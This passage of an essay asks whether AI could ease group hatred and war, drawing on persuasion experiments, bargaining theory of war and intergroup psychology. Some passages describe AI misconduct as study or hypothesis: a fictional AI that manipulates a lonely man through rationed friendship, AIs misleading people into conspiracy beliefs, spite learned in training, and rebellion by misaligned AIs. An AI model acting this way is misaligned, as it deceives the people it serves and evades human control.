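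| The same conversation | Favourability towards Jews among people who disliked them | 7 points higher | No clear difference after about 5 weeks |
| AI plays a Republican (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 10 points higher | 1 point higher after a week, which may be chance |
| AI argues for a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement | 13 points higher | 2 points higher after 5 to 10 months |
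| Humans argue for a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement | 7 points higher | No detectable difference after 5 to 10 months |

Beliefs about particular facts seem to last better than feelings about groups. The comparison is rough because the intervals and measures differ, and some estimates of how long warmer feelings last are more optimistic. When Rabb and colleagues tracked changes in individuals' ratings, they estimated that about half of the gain in favourability remained a month later. Lira Luttges and colleagues found a small effect on warmth that lasted the week when they combined two of their samples. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who has learned that a document is a forgery will find little in daily life to persuade him that it is genuine, while watching the news keeps renewing his dislike of the other party.

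Human interventions have the same weakness. *Prejudice Reduction: Progress and Challenges* (2021), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues, reviewed 418 experiments. About three-quarters tested brief, undemanding treatments whose long-term effects are unclear, and there were signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results. The most ambitious studies often found limited effects. Most of the AI experiments are large and had their main analysis fixed in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. But they also tested brief treatments, mostly on people paid to answer online surveys.

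An AI could repeat these conversations every day at almost no cost, which no canvasser can do, but nobody has shown that repetition would make any warmer feelings last. Hostile people would also have to keep coming back without being paid, and many may prefer an AI adviser that agrees with them.

### Informing a person and changing him

The AI in Hackenburg's experiments was more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote about 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and persuaded people no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Across all types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The number of false claims had almost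 no relationship to whether participants felt that the other side had made things up.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the people it misled reported more trust in AI than those it corrected. More encouragingly, arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and instructing the AI to say only accurate things greatly weakened its ability to promote a conspiracy. Developers have to impose that constraint, because users will not notice when it is missing.

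A person who becomes less hostile after such a conversation may therefore have learned something, or may just have run out of counterarguments. An AI could also make someone less hostile without making any claims. Suppose that Martin, the fictional bigot of the previous section, is lonely. An AI works this out from his messages and becomes his closest friend. It is a little warmer to him when he doesn't insult the minority in his town than when he does. After a year he no longer hates them, but he has learned nothing about them and does not know why he changed.

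Most people would call that manipulation, though philosophers disagree about why. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. The AI's friendship clearly fits that definition. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines it roughly as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards. This fits less easily, because the AI may sincerely think Martin should feel goodwill towards his neighbours, even though it gave him a bad reason to. Under both definitions, showing Martin a forged waiting list for council houses is manipulation, but showing him the true one is not.

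Selective truth-telling is harder to classify. The AI might tell Martin only true, moving stories about members of the minority and leave out anything that reflects badly on them. If he knows it is making their case, he can allow for this, as a juror does with a defence lawyer. If he thinks he is getting a fair sample, the AI is exploiting his trust even though it never lies.

One reply is that people often change each other's preferences without giving reasons, and we usually approve. Parents teach children to share long before the children can assess an argument for sharing. Playing on a football team that mixes two ethnic groups can make players fond of each other without teaching them any facts. If Pettigrew and Tropp are right that contact works more by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy than by adding knowledge, then some of the best methods of reducing prejudice do not work mainly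 by informing people. Anyone who objects to an AI changing Martin's feelings would seem to have to object to the football team too.

The reply is right that changing a feeling without an argument is not always manipulation, but Martin's false friend differs from the team in two ways. The players spend time with real members of the other group and would probably like them less if they turned out to be cruel or lazy, so their affection depends partly on what the others are like. Martin's new attitude depends only on his need for company, and the same treatment could have taught him to hate any group the AI chose. The coach can also tell the players why he mixed the team without spoiling the result. If the AI told Martin why it had befriended him, he would feel betrayed, and his old opinions might return.

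Neither test is exact. Teachers do not explain all their purposes to small children, and a coach could pick only the most charming members of a group. But the tests still help in assessing the experiments. Conversations with an imitation Republican pass the first test to the extent that the imitation is accurate, and would fail it if the designers made every group equally delightful. Jeboda and colleagues told participants that they would discuss "randomly chosen topics" with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and monitor their attitudes. The researchers explained this afterwards, as research ethics require, but a company or government using the same chatbot might never do so.

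Consent matters too. If a woman ashamed of her fear of a group asked an AI to help her lose it by whatever gentle means work, she could hardly complain afterwards that it had appealed to her emotions. Manipulation without consent might also be justified in an emergency. If Martin were on his way to set fire to a neighbour's house, few would blame an AI for lying to delay him. Changing the feelings of millions of people who have harmed nobody is much harder to justify, however unpleasant those feelings are. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give great influence to the companies that build it, because they decide which positions it will argue for. Anyone who could use it to remove a whole country's hatreds could presumably also use it to create new ones.

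The method matters even to someone who cares only about the result, because it affects whether the result lasts. If an AI ended Martin's hostility by overwhelming him with claims or by rationing its friendship, another AI could restore the hostility the same way, and he would have nothing to resist it with. But if he gave up his resentment because he had seen the waiting list, he could check the list again when another AI tried to revive that resentment.

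## Two enemies who know everything about each other

Even if an AI could not make two hostile peoples like each other, it might be able to stop them from fighting. War destroys things both sides want, so even enemies would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the terms the war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they so often fail to. Fearon, a political scientist, set aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who order wars that other people suffer for, and looked for causes that would remain if every country behaved like a single rational person. He found two convincing. Countries have secrets about their strength and determination and reasons to lie about them, and they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping a deal. Perfect knowledge would remove the first cause but not the second.

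### The range of acceptable deals

Suppose that countries A and B both claim a territory that is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. In general, if A wins with probability p and the war does damage cA to A and cB to B, the acceptable deals run from p − cA to p + cB. The width of this range is the total damage, cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

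Now suppose B's generals put A's chance of winning at only 0.3. B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.4. A still insists on at least 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. If B learns that A's chance is really 0.6, both sides will again accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia conceded little because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. The Japanese knew more, thanks to good spies and recent reforms to their own army. Fearon explains that they could not simply tell the Russians what they knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about Japanese soldiers, and a convincing account of how Japan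 planned to win would have made winning harder.

Countries can also agree about who is stronger and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.6 but not how much B dreads a war. There is a 60 percent chance that B considers war as bad as losing 0.3 of the territory, and a 40 percent chance that B considers it only as bad as losing 0.1. If A demands 0.7 of the territory, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if it has the greater dread of war. Otherwise B will fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so A makes it and runs a 40 percent risk of war. B could announce that it has little dread of war, but it would say this even if it were terrified, so A learns nothing from the announcement. If A knew how much B dreaded war, it would demand exactly as much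 as B would accept, and they would not fight.

Perfect information would therefore prevent many wars, but the terms of peace would depend on military strength, and neither side would have to think any better of the other. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the deals both sides would accept would give A between 0.8 and 1. An AI that accurately informed a weak minority about a powerful majority might save the minority from a hopeless war by persuading it to give up nearly everything.

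### Agreeing about the odds

Fearon assumes, following the economist John Harsanyi, that two rational people with the same information will reach the same estimate of how likely something is. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the mathematician Robert Aumann, proves a theorem that also covers people whose information differs. If two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has any private information, and their later estimates of an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

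Aumann shows why the last condition matters with an example, adapted here to cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann puts the chance at 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out the 4, puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they disagree. Bob does not know that Ann knows his estimate. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, and in that case Ann could not be sure that he had ruled out the 4.

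Ann and Bob can resolve this by telling each other their estimates. Bob says "one third", so everyone can rule out the 4. If the card were the 3, Ann would now know it and say "zero". She says "one half" again, so Bob concludes that the card is a 1 or a 2 and changes his estimate to one half. They now agree, although neither has told the other what they saw.

If two governments met Aumann's conditions, they could not both go to war expecting to win. But the conversation only works if Ann and Bob believe each other, and enemies usually don't. Enemies may also start from different priors. Two nations that have taught their children opposite stories about their soldiers' courage could study the same intelligence files and reach different conclusions. Aumann observes that even people who respect each other's opinions disagree heartily about probabilities. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested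 to him that this may be because they disregard unpleasant information.

Better reasoning might matter here as much as better information. Fearon argued that if governments disagreed about their relative strength mainly because of military secrets, a leader whose opponent stood firm should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, so he suspected that errors in judging a complicated world may be a more important cause of such disagreements than secrecy. A superintelligent adviser could correct these errors if leaders listened to it.

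The theorem is about beliefs and implies nothing about preferences. Two enemies might agree that a besieged city has a 90 percent chance of falling, while one hopes it will and the other dreads it. Agreeing completely about the facts gives them a common basis for bargaining, but they still want different outcomes.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second cause of war can operate even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B dispute an oil field that produces oil worth 1 every year. Both value next year's oil at 0.9 of this year's, so all the oil from this year on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war costs each side 1, once, and the winner keeps the field forever. A has a 0.8 chance of winning today, but B is rearming, and from next year A's chance will be only 0.3. Both sides know all of this.

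If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If A waits, B could fight next year and expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so B will not settle for less than 6, and at most 4 remains for A. The most B can offer A for waiting is all of this year's oil and then that 4, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A. This is less than 7, so A attacks.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 7 | 1 |
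| A gets four-fifths of the oil every year | 8 | 2 |
| The most generous offer that B would keep | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Both sides would prefer the deal in the second row to war. B would sign it today, but next year it could get at least 6 by fighting and 2 by keeping its word. A knows this, so it doesn't sign. This is a commitment problem. Even if B is sincere today, complete knowledge only makes it clearer to A that B won't keep its promise.

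*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general rule for such cases. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than peace would save. In the example, what B could get by fighting rises from 1 to 6. Because the 6 is a year away, it is worth 5.4 today, an increase of 4.4, while peace would save only the 2 that the war costs. If the shift were slower and A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, A could get up to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 by waiting and would have no reason to attack.

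Fearon stresses that in this situation the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. The rising country may therefore benefit from giving away some of its new strength. Fearon suggests that this explains a custom in older European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too.

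A large advantage in striking first has a similar effect. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely promise not to. In the territorial example, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. Some divisions would still be better for both sides than war, but under any of them, at least one side would do better by attacking first.

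Sometimes the disputed thing is a source of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to extract more concessions. Both sides probably wanted to avoid the Winter War that followed.

Powell thinks that researchers have relied too heavily on secrecy to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows very well what the other can do and how determined it is, so ignorance probably isn't why the war continues. He adds that learning about an enemy can make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. As it became more certain, it concluded that he wanted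 more than it was willing to give.

His article also drops the assumption that a country acts like a single person. A ruling faction may choose a war that makes the country poorer if victory would help it stay in power. Its rivals at home might promise to look after the faction if it kept the peace and lost office, but they would have no reason to keep that promise later. Voters with perfect information would know why their leaders wanted war, but this would help only if they could remove those leaders in time.

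### The dispute over 1914

Scholars disagree about how much misjudgement and fear of a future shift in power each contributed to the First World War. The case for misjudgement rests on the crisis of July 1914, after Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders had expected such threats whether or not Russia meant to fight. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly.

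The case for a commitment problem starts with Russia's growing army. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans until Austria-Hungary, their main ally, fell apart. Russia might gladly have promised restraint in return for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". The political scientist Jack Levy argues that such fears rarely cause a war by themselves. Another school, associated with the historian Fritz Fischer, holds that Germany simply wanted the war.

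Fearon thinks the two causes worked together. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, which is hard to explain if they were set on a preventive war. But their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war. If he is right, an AI that told every government the truth in July 1914 might well have prevented that war. It could also have told them how terrible the war would be, which would have widened the range of acceptable deals. But Germany would have had the same reason to fear Russia's growth the following summer, and better forecasts might have made that fear worse.

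### Thrones and holy places

Some things seem impossible to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and two religions may each want sole possession of the same shrine. If A will accept no less than half of something and B no less than three-tenths, but one of them must have all of it, no settlement will satisfy both, even if they know everything about each other.

One reply is that A and B could agree on a lottery that gives the shrine to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, the same chances as in a war but without the damage. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families. Countries can also compensate each other with money or land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from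 Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result but can still expect 0.3 from a war. Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. He compares the lottery to arbitration between two companies, which saves them the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

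Some opponents would also refuse to settle a dispute by lottery. Fearon points out that when France and Prussia quarrelled over the Spanish throne in 1870, doubtless nobody thought of having the candidates take turns as king, because this would have violated too many conventions. Believers might similarly think it blasphemous to gamble for a shrine. Since they would object to the lottery itself, no information about the odds would make it acceptable to them.

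### When each side wants the other to lose

So far, A and B have cared only about their own gains and losses, which leaves out much of what people mean by hatred. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, since for them war may not be a loss at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, examines a different motive, spite, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). The Center defines spite as a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The target can be everyone, people who have wronged the agent, or a particular group. The Center argues that a spiteful agent minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and gains more from victory because the loser ends up with less.

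Neither Fearon nor the Center puts a number on this effect. The calculation below is an extension of Fearon's model made for this purpose and does not come from either of them. Let each side subtract s times the other's payoff from its own. If s is 0, there is no spite. If s is 1, a side would pay up to 1 to make its enemy lose 1. When A gets a share x in peace and B gets 1 − x, A values the deal at

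x − s(1 − x) = (1 + s)x − s

If a war would cost each side c, A values it at

(p − c) − s(1 − p − c) = (1 + s)p − s − (1 − s)c

A prefers peace when the first value is higher. Cancelling s and dividing by 1 + s gives

x > p − c(1 − s)/(1 + s)

The same steps for B give

x < p + c(1 − s)/(1 + s)

Without spite, the range of acceptable deals is 2c wide. With spite, it is 2c × (1 − s)/(1 + s) wide. Both of the Center's effects appear in that fraction. The numerator shrinks because each side's pleasure in the other's loss partly offsets its own loss in a war. The denominator grows because each side now values territory both for its own sake and because the enemy goes without it. The table uses the original numbers, p = 0.6 and c = 0.1.

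| Spite (s) | Shares for A that both sides accept | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 1 | only 0.60, which is no better than war | 0 |

When s is above 1, any division of what they are fighting over would leave at least one side preferring to fight, even if they agreed on the odds and could trust each other. Most real enemies probably feel less spite than that, but moderate spite still makes ignorance more dangerous. Without spite, A and B can differ by up to 0.2 in their estimates of A's chance of winning and still find a deal. At s = 0.5, a difference of 0.07 is enough to rule one out. An AI that corrected such errors would therefore be most useful to people who hate each other moderately, but it could not make a deal possible when s is above 1.

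One-sided spite hurts the other party even when there is no war. If only A is spiteful, with s = 0.5, B's limit is still 0.70, but A will no longer settle for less than 0.57, so B has to offer more to avoid war.

In notes on human behaviour, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that few people want to harm others in general, but that the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. Spite towards outsiders is fairly widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes. Punishment deters further wrongdoing, but people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, which suggests that they also want it for its own sake. The Center also notes that negotiators tend to overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, a mistake that can look like spite. Better information should correct that mistake, but it would not directly reduce spite.

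### AI as inspector and enforcer

Since secrecy and broken promises cause wars between rational enemies, a machine that could verify facts and enforce treaties might prevent such wars without changing how anyone feels. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers several such technologies. One is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States might someday use something similar to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack, without helping an enemy find them. A reliable lie detector could show whether a leader means to fight. In July 1914, it would have let Russia's foreign minister prove that he was not bluffing.

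It is harder to make sure that each side keeps its promises. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 percent of the disputed resources. These make it stronger, and it can then demand more. To prevent this, each country could deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the treaty. In the dispute over the oil field, the least A could accept is all of the first year's oil and two-thirds of it afterwards. That would leave B with 3.3 from then on, while fighting would give it 6, so B's deposit would have to be worth at least 2.7 in the second year. Both sides would also have to trust whoever held the money. Enemies could instead build "treaty bots", machines that carry out an agreement whether or not its makers still like it.

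Assadi is not certain that any of this would work, because technology may help liars as much as inspectors. He cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads before their owner dismantled them. The software had to cheat while looking honest to expert readers. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have received credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Two enemies building a treaty bot together would each have reason to try something similar.

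Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate easily because they could show each other their code. Assadi replies that if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than our brains are to us. Greater intelligence would make AIs better at detecting tricks but also better at inventing them, and it is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

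The arrival of powerful AI could itself cause a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race between states to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A country that expects its rival to build it first is in A's position in the dispute over the oil field, because power is about to shift suddenly and perhaps permanently. The rival could promise to share the benefits, but once it had superintelligence, perhaps nobody could enforce that promise.

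The ability to make binding promises can also backfire. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes AIs that can prove they are bound to a policy, such as cooperating if and only if the other side has bound itself to do the same. This could make many new deals possible. But suppose A's AI has irrevocably committed to accept no less than 0.65 of the territory, while B's AI has committed to concede no more than 0.55. They will fight, although both know that any share from 0.5 to 0.7 would have been better for both than fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk is looking for changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was. These changes could reduce the damage from a failed negotiation without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair, though a party that had already locked in an incompatible commitment might be unable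 to adopt them.

Fearon notes that dislike of risk widens the range of acceptable deals, because a guaranteed share is then worth more than a gamble with the same average result. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies this to conflict between humans and AIs whose goals differ from ours. An AI that disliked risk enough would prefer a small guaranteed payment, perhaps as little as ten cents a day, to a rebellion that might fail. People's promise to pay would be believable because keeping it would cost them almost nothing. This depends on developers being able to make an AI averse to risk even when they have failed to give it the right goals.

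AIs could also be spiteful themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests several ways training might cause this. If developers repeatedly keep whichever AI scores highest against its competitors, an AI can succeed by lowering the others' scores, and it may come to want this for its own sake. Spite could also benefit an AI by frightening opponents into giving way, as B did when it faced a spiteful A. The Center proposes judging AIs by their own results rather than their rank, rewarding them for helping others, and removing examples of spite from the human behaviour they learn to imitate. It is not confident that these measures would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong. Developers would also need to distinguish spite from justified punishment, since an AI that enforces a treaty must be willing to penalise whoever breaks it.

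## Hostility when there is enough for everyone

The enemies in the previous section fought over territory and oil. If AI made energy, food and housing so cheap that everybody had plenty, such enemies might have little left to fight over, and the hatred that grew out of the fighting might fade too. Whether it fades depends on what causes hostility between groups. Psychologists have studied this by creating new groups and observing what turns them against each other.

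### Two groups at a summer camp

Realistic conflict theory holds that groups become hostile because they compete for things that only one of them can have. Its most famous evidence comes from a summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in Oklahoma in 1954. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes how 22 boys of about eleven were taken to Robbers Cave State Park. The boys were strangers to one another but had very similar backgrounds. All were healthy, Protestant, doing well at school and from settled middle-class families. The staff put them in two groups and kept the groups apart at first. One group named itself the Rattlers and the other the Eagles, and each made a flag and came to regard parts of the camp as its own.

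The staff then announced a tournament. The winning group would get a trophy, and each member would get a medal and a four-bladed knife. The losers would get nothing. One Eagle suggested making friends with the other boys so that nobody would hold a grudge. The next day, when the groups met for the first time, he started the name-calling by shouting "Dirty Shirt" at a Rattler. After losing a tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. Fist fights and cabin raids followed, and in the end neither group wanted anything to do with the other.

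In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif explains how the staff tried to reconcile the two groups of boys. Eating and watching films together did not help, because the boys used these occasions to insult each other. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply failed, a film the boys wanted cost more than either group could pay, and the vehicle that was to fetch their food needed repair when everyone was hungry. The groups cooperated each time. At first they resumed quarreling as soon as a problem was over, but the quarrels faded after several more problems. During the conflict, 21 percent of one group's ratings of the other were of the harshest kind, such as "all of them are stinkers", and this later fell to 1.5 percent. In the other group it fell from 36.5 to 6 percent. By the end, 23 percent of one group's choices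 of friends and 36 percent of the other's were boys from the opposing group.

Sherif did not try to correct the boys' opinions of each other with facts, because earlier research suggested that people ignore favourable information about a group they dislike. But Sherif and colleagues noticed that the boys asked about each other unprompted once the groups were working together. Two hostile groups might therefore be more willing to listen to an AI with accurate information about them if they already needed each other.

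None of these boys was poor or hungry when the hostility began. The staff had created a shortage by offering knives only to the winning group. Knives for everyone would have ended that shortage, but only one group could still have won the tournament. The hostility later faded while the boys were dealing with shortages of water and food. A superintelligent AI that prevented such shortages could remove some causes of conflict, but rival groups would also have fewer reasons to help each other and so fewer chances to make peace.

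The staff influenced the experiment much more than textbook summaries suggest. According to their own report, they adjusted the points for cabin inspections and similar events to keep the scores close. They also made sure the Eagles won the final treasure hunt, because two homesick Eagles had already left and the group might have fallen apart if it lost. After the Eagles burned the flag, the staff timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find the remains before the Eagles arrived.

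According to Australian Book Review, Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys* describes a nearly identical study from 1953 that Sherif abandoned and then suppressed when it did not go to plan. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* places that camp in Middle Grove, New York, where the groups called themselves Panthers and Pythons. "Suppressed" may be too strong, since the researchers acknowledged in the 1961 report that they had to stop the study because the boys blamed the camp's administration for the friction. The episode matters to the theory because it shows that competing groups may blame whoever organised the competition instead of each other.

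Perry's own evidence also has limits. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) says that nobody had ever told the boys they were in an experiment, and that sixty years later many remembered little of it. What they did remember was surprisingly consistent with the official record. She also says she added some dialogue and inferred some of the boys' feelings. Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018) concludes that the experiment now looks manipulated to produce the results Sherif wanted, but that the theory may still be right, which seems fair. The camp shows that competition can make similar, comfortable children hate each other when adults keep the rivalry going, but not how often this would happen without the adults.

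Evidence in the official report also suggests that competition for prizes was not the whole cause. Before the staff announced any prizes, and before the groups had met, the Rattlers heard other boys playing on "their" ball field and resented it. Both groups were already demanding a match, though each knew almost nothing about the other except that it existed.

### Groups with nothing at stake between them

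Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), he, Michael Billig and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 schoolboys aged 14 and 15. The boys said which paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky they liked. The researchers then told each boy privately that his taste put him in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, but they had actually assigned the groups at random. The groups had no history, never met and had nothing to compete for.

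Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give any to himself. In one task, he chose a column from a table like this one, where each point was worth a tenth of a penny.

| Boy in his own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in the other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
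| Lead of his own group | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

A boy who wanted his own group to have as much money as possible would choose the last column, which also takes the most money from the experimenters. One who wanted equality would choose 13 each. The only obvious reason to choose a column further left is to give his own group a bigger lead, since each step left takes one point from his group and two from the other. A boy who cared only about the money would have to be quite spiteful to do this, with s above 0.5 on the previous section's scale.

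The boys' choices leaned clearly towards the left. Most did not go to the extreme, because they also cared about fairness, but on average they gave up some of their own group's money to keep it ahead. This is a serious problem for the hope that abundance would end rivalry, because both groups could have had more money at no cost to either.

Tajfel and his colleague John Turner later explained such results with social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their self-esteem on the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. If that is right, making everyone richer would not satisfy this desire, because two groups cannot both come out ahead in the same comparison.

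The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi did much to develop a rival explanation. The boys knew that others were dividing money too, and they may have expected members of their own group to favour them and done the same in return. Karp, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993) by paying some participants a fixed sum, so that nobody else's choices could affect what they received. These participants did not favour their own group.

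The two explanations have different implications for a rich society. A fixed payment is a little like an income that AI guarantees to everybody. Such an income should weaken favouritism if people favour their own group because they may need its help, but it should make no difference if they do so because they want their group to be ahead.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined many experiments, including some with real groups such as nationalities. On average, people were 0.32 standard deviations more generous or cooperative towards members of their own group, a small to medium effect. The effect was 0.42 where people's results depended on each other's choices and 0.19 where one person decided how much to give another, who could not respond. The exchange of favours may therefore account for a good part of the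 effect, though some favouritism remained where nobody could return the favour. Such exchange also does not easily explain the choices of Tajfel's boys, who could have given their own group more money by choosing a column further to the right.

Favouring one's own group is also much milder than hatred. Balliet and colleagues found that people were especially cooperative with members of their own group, but not especially uncooperative with outsiders. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues asked people in 1992 to distribute unpleasant noise instead of money, belonging to a trivial group was no longer enough to make them favour their own side. The Eagles did burn their rivals' flag, but only after they had lived together for days and lost a tug-of-war. People probably need very little reason to prefer their own group, but usually need a further reason, such as a contest or a threat, to want to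 hurt another one. Abundance could remove many of those further reasons.

### Richer neighbours

One reason for conflict is that other people have things worth taking. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel, who supervised his paper, on two opposite effects of prosperity. You have more to gain by robbing a wealthier neighbour, but as you become wealthier yourself, you care less about each additional dollar. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough that the second effect outweighs the first, so growth makes conflict less attractive.

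The result depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The following calculation illustrates this and does not come from Garfinkel or Assadi. Suppose that you and your neighbour each have wealth w, and that you could seize everything he owns. Your wealth would rise from w to 2w. Economists often assume that the satisfaction people get from wealth, which they call utility, is the logarithm of wealth. In that case, the robbery would add

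ln(2w) − ln(w) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The w cancels out, so you would gain exactly as much whether you were both beggars or both billionaires. Garfinkel's two effects are equal. If utility is −1/w instead, people become satisfied faster, and the robbery adds

−1/(2w) + 1/w = 1/(2w)

The gain from robbery halves each time wealth doubles, so growth gradually makes robbery pointless. But you might instead care only about rank. If being richer than your neighbour is worth 1 to you and being equal to him is worth 0, then robbing him when you are equal gains you 1, however rich you both are.

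| What you care about | Gain when w = 1 | Gain when w = 10 | Gain when w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit of wealth equally | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| The logarithm of wealth | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/w | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Only being richer than your neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Robbery is also dangerous, which makes growth more peaceful than the table suggests. Suppose you have a one in ten chance of being killed if you attack your neighbour, and that dying is as bad as living on a bare subsistence of w = 1, where the logarithm is 0. Your expected utility is 0.9 × ln(2w) if you attack and ln(w) if you stay at home, so attacking is worthwhile only while w is below 2⁹, or 512 times subsistence. Above that, the risk of death outweighs the loot, even though the loot would add as much utility as before. Assadi similarly expects wealth to make more deals acceptable if utility is logarithmic,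 or flattens out even faster, and if refusing to bargain carries a substantial risk. But someone who cares only about rank has no more to lose when everyone is rich than when everyone is poor.

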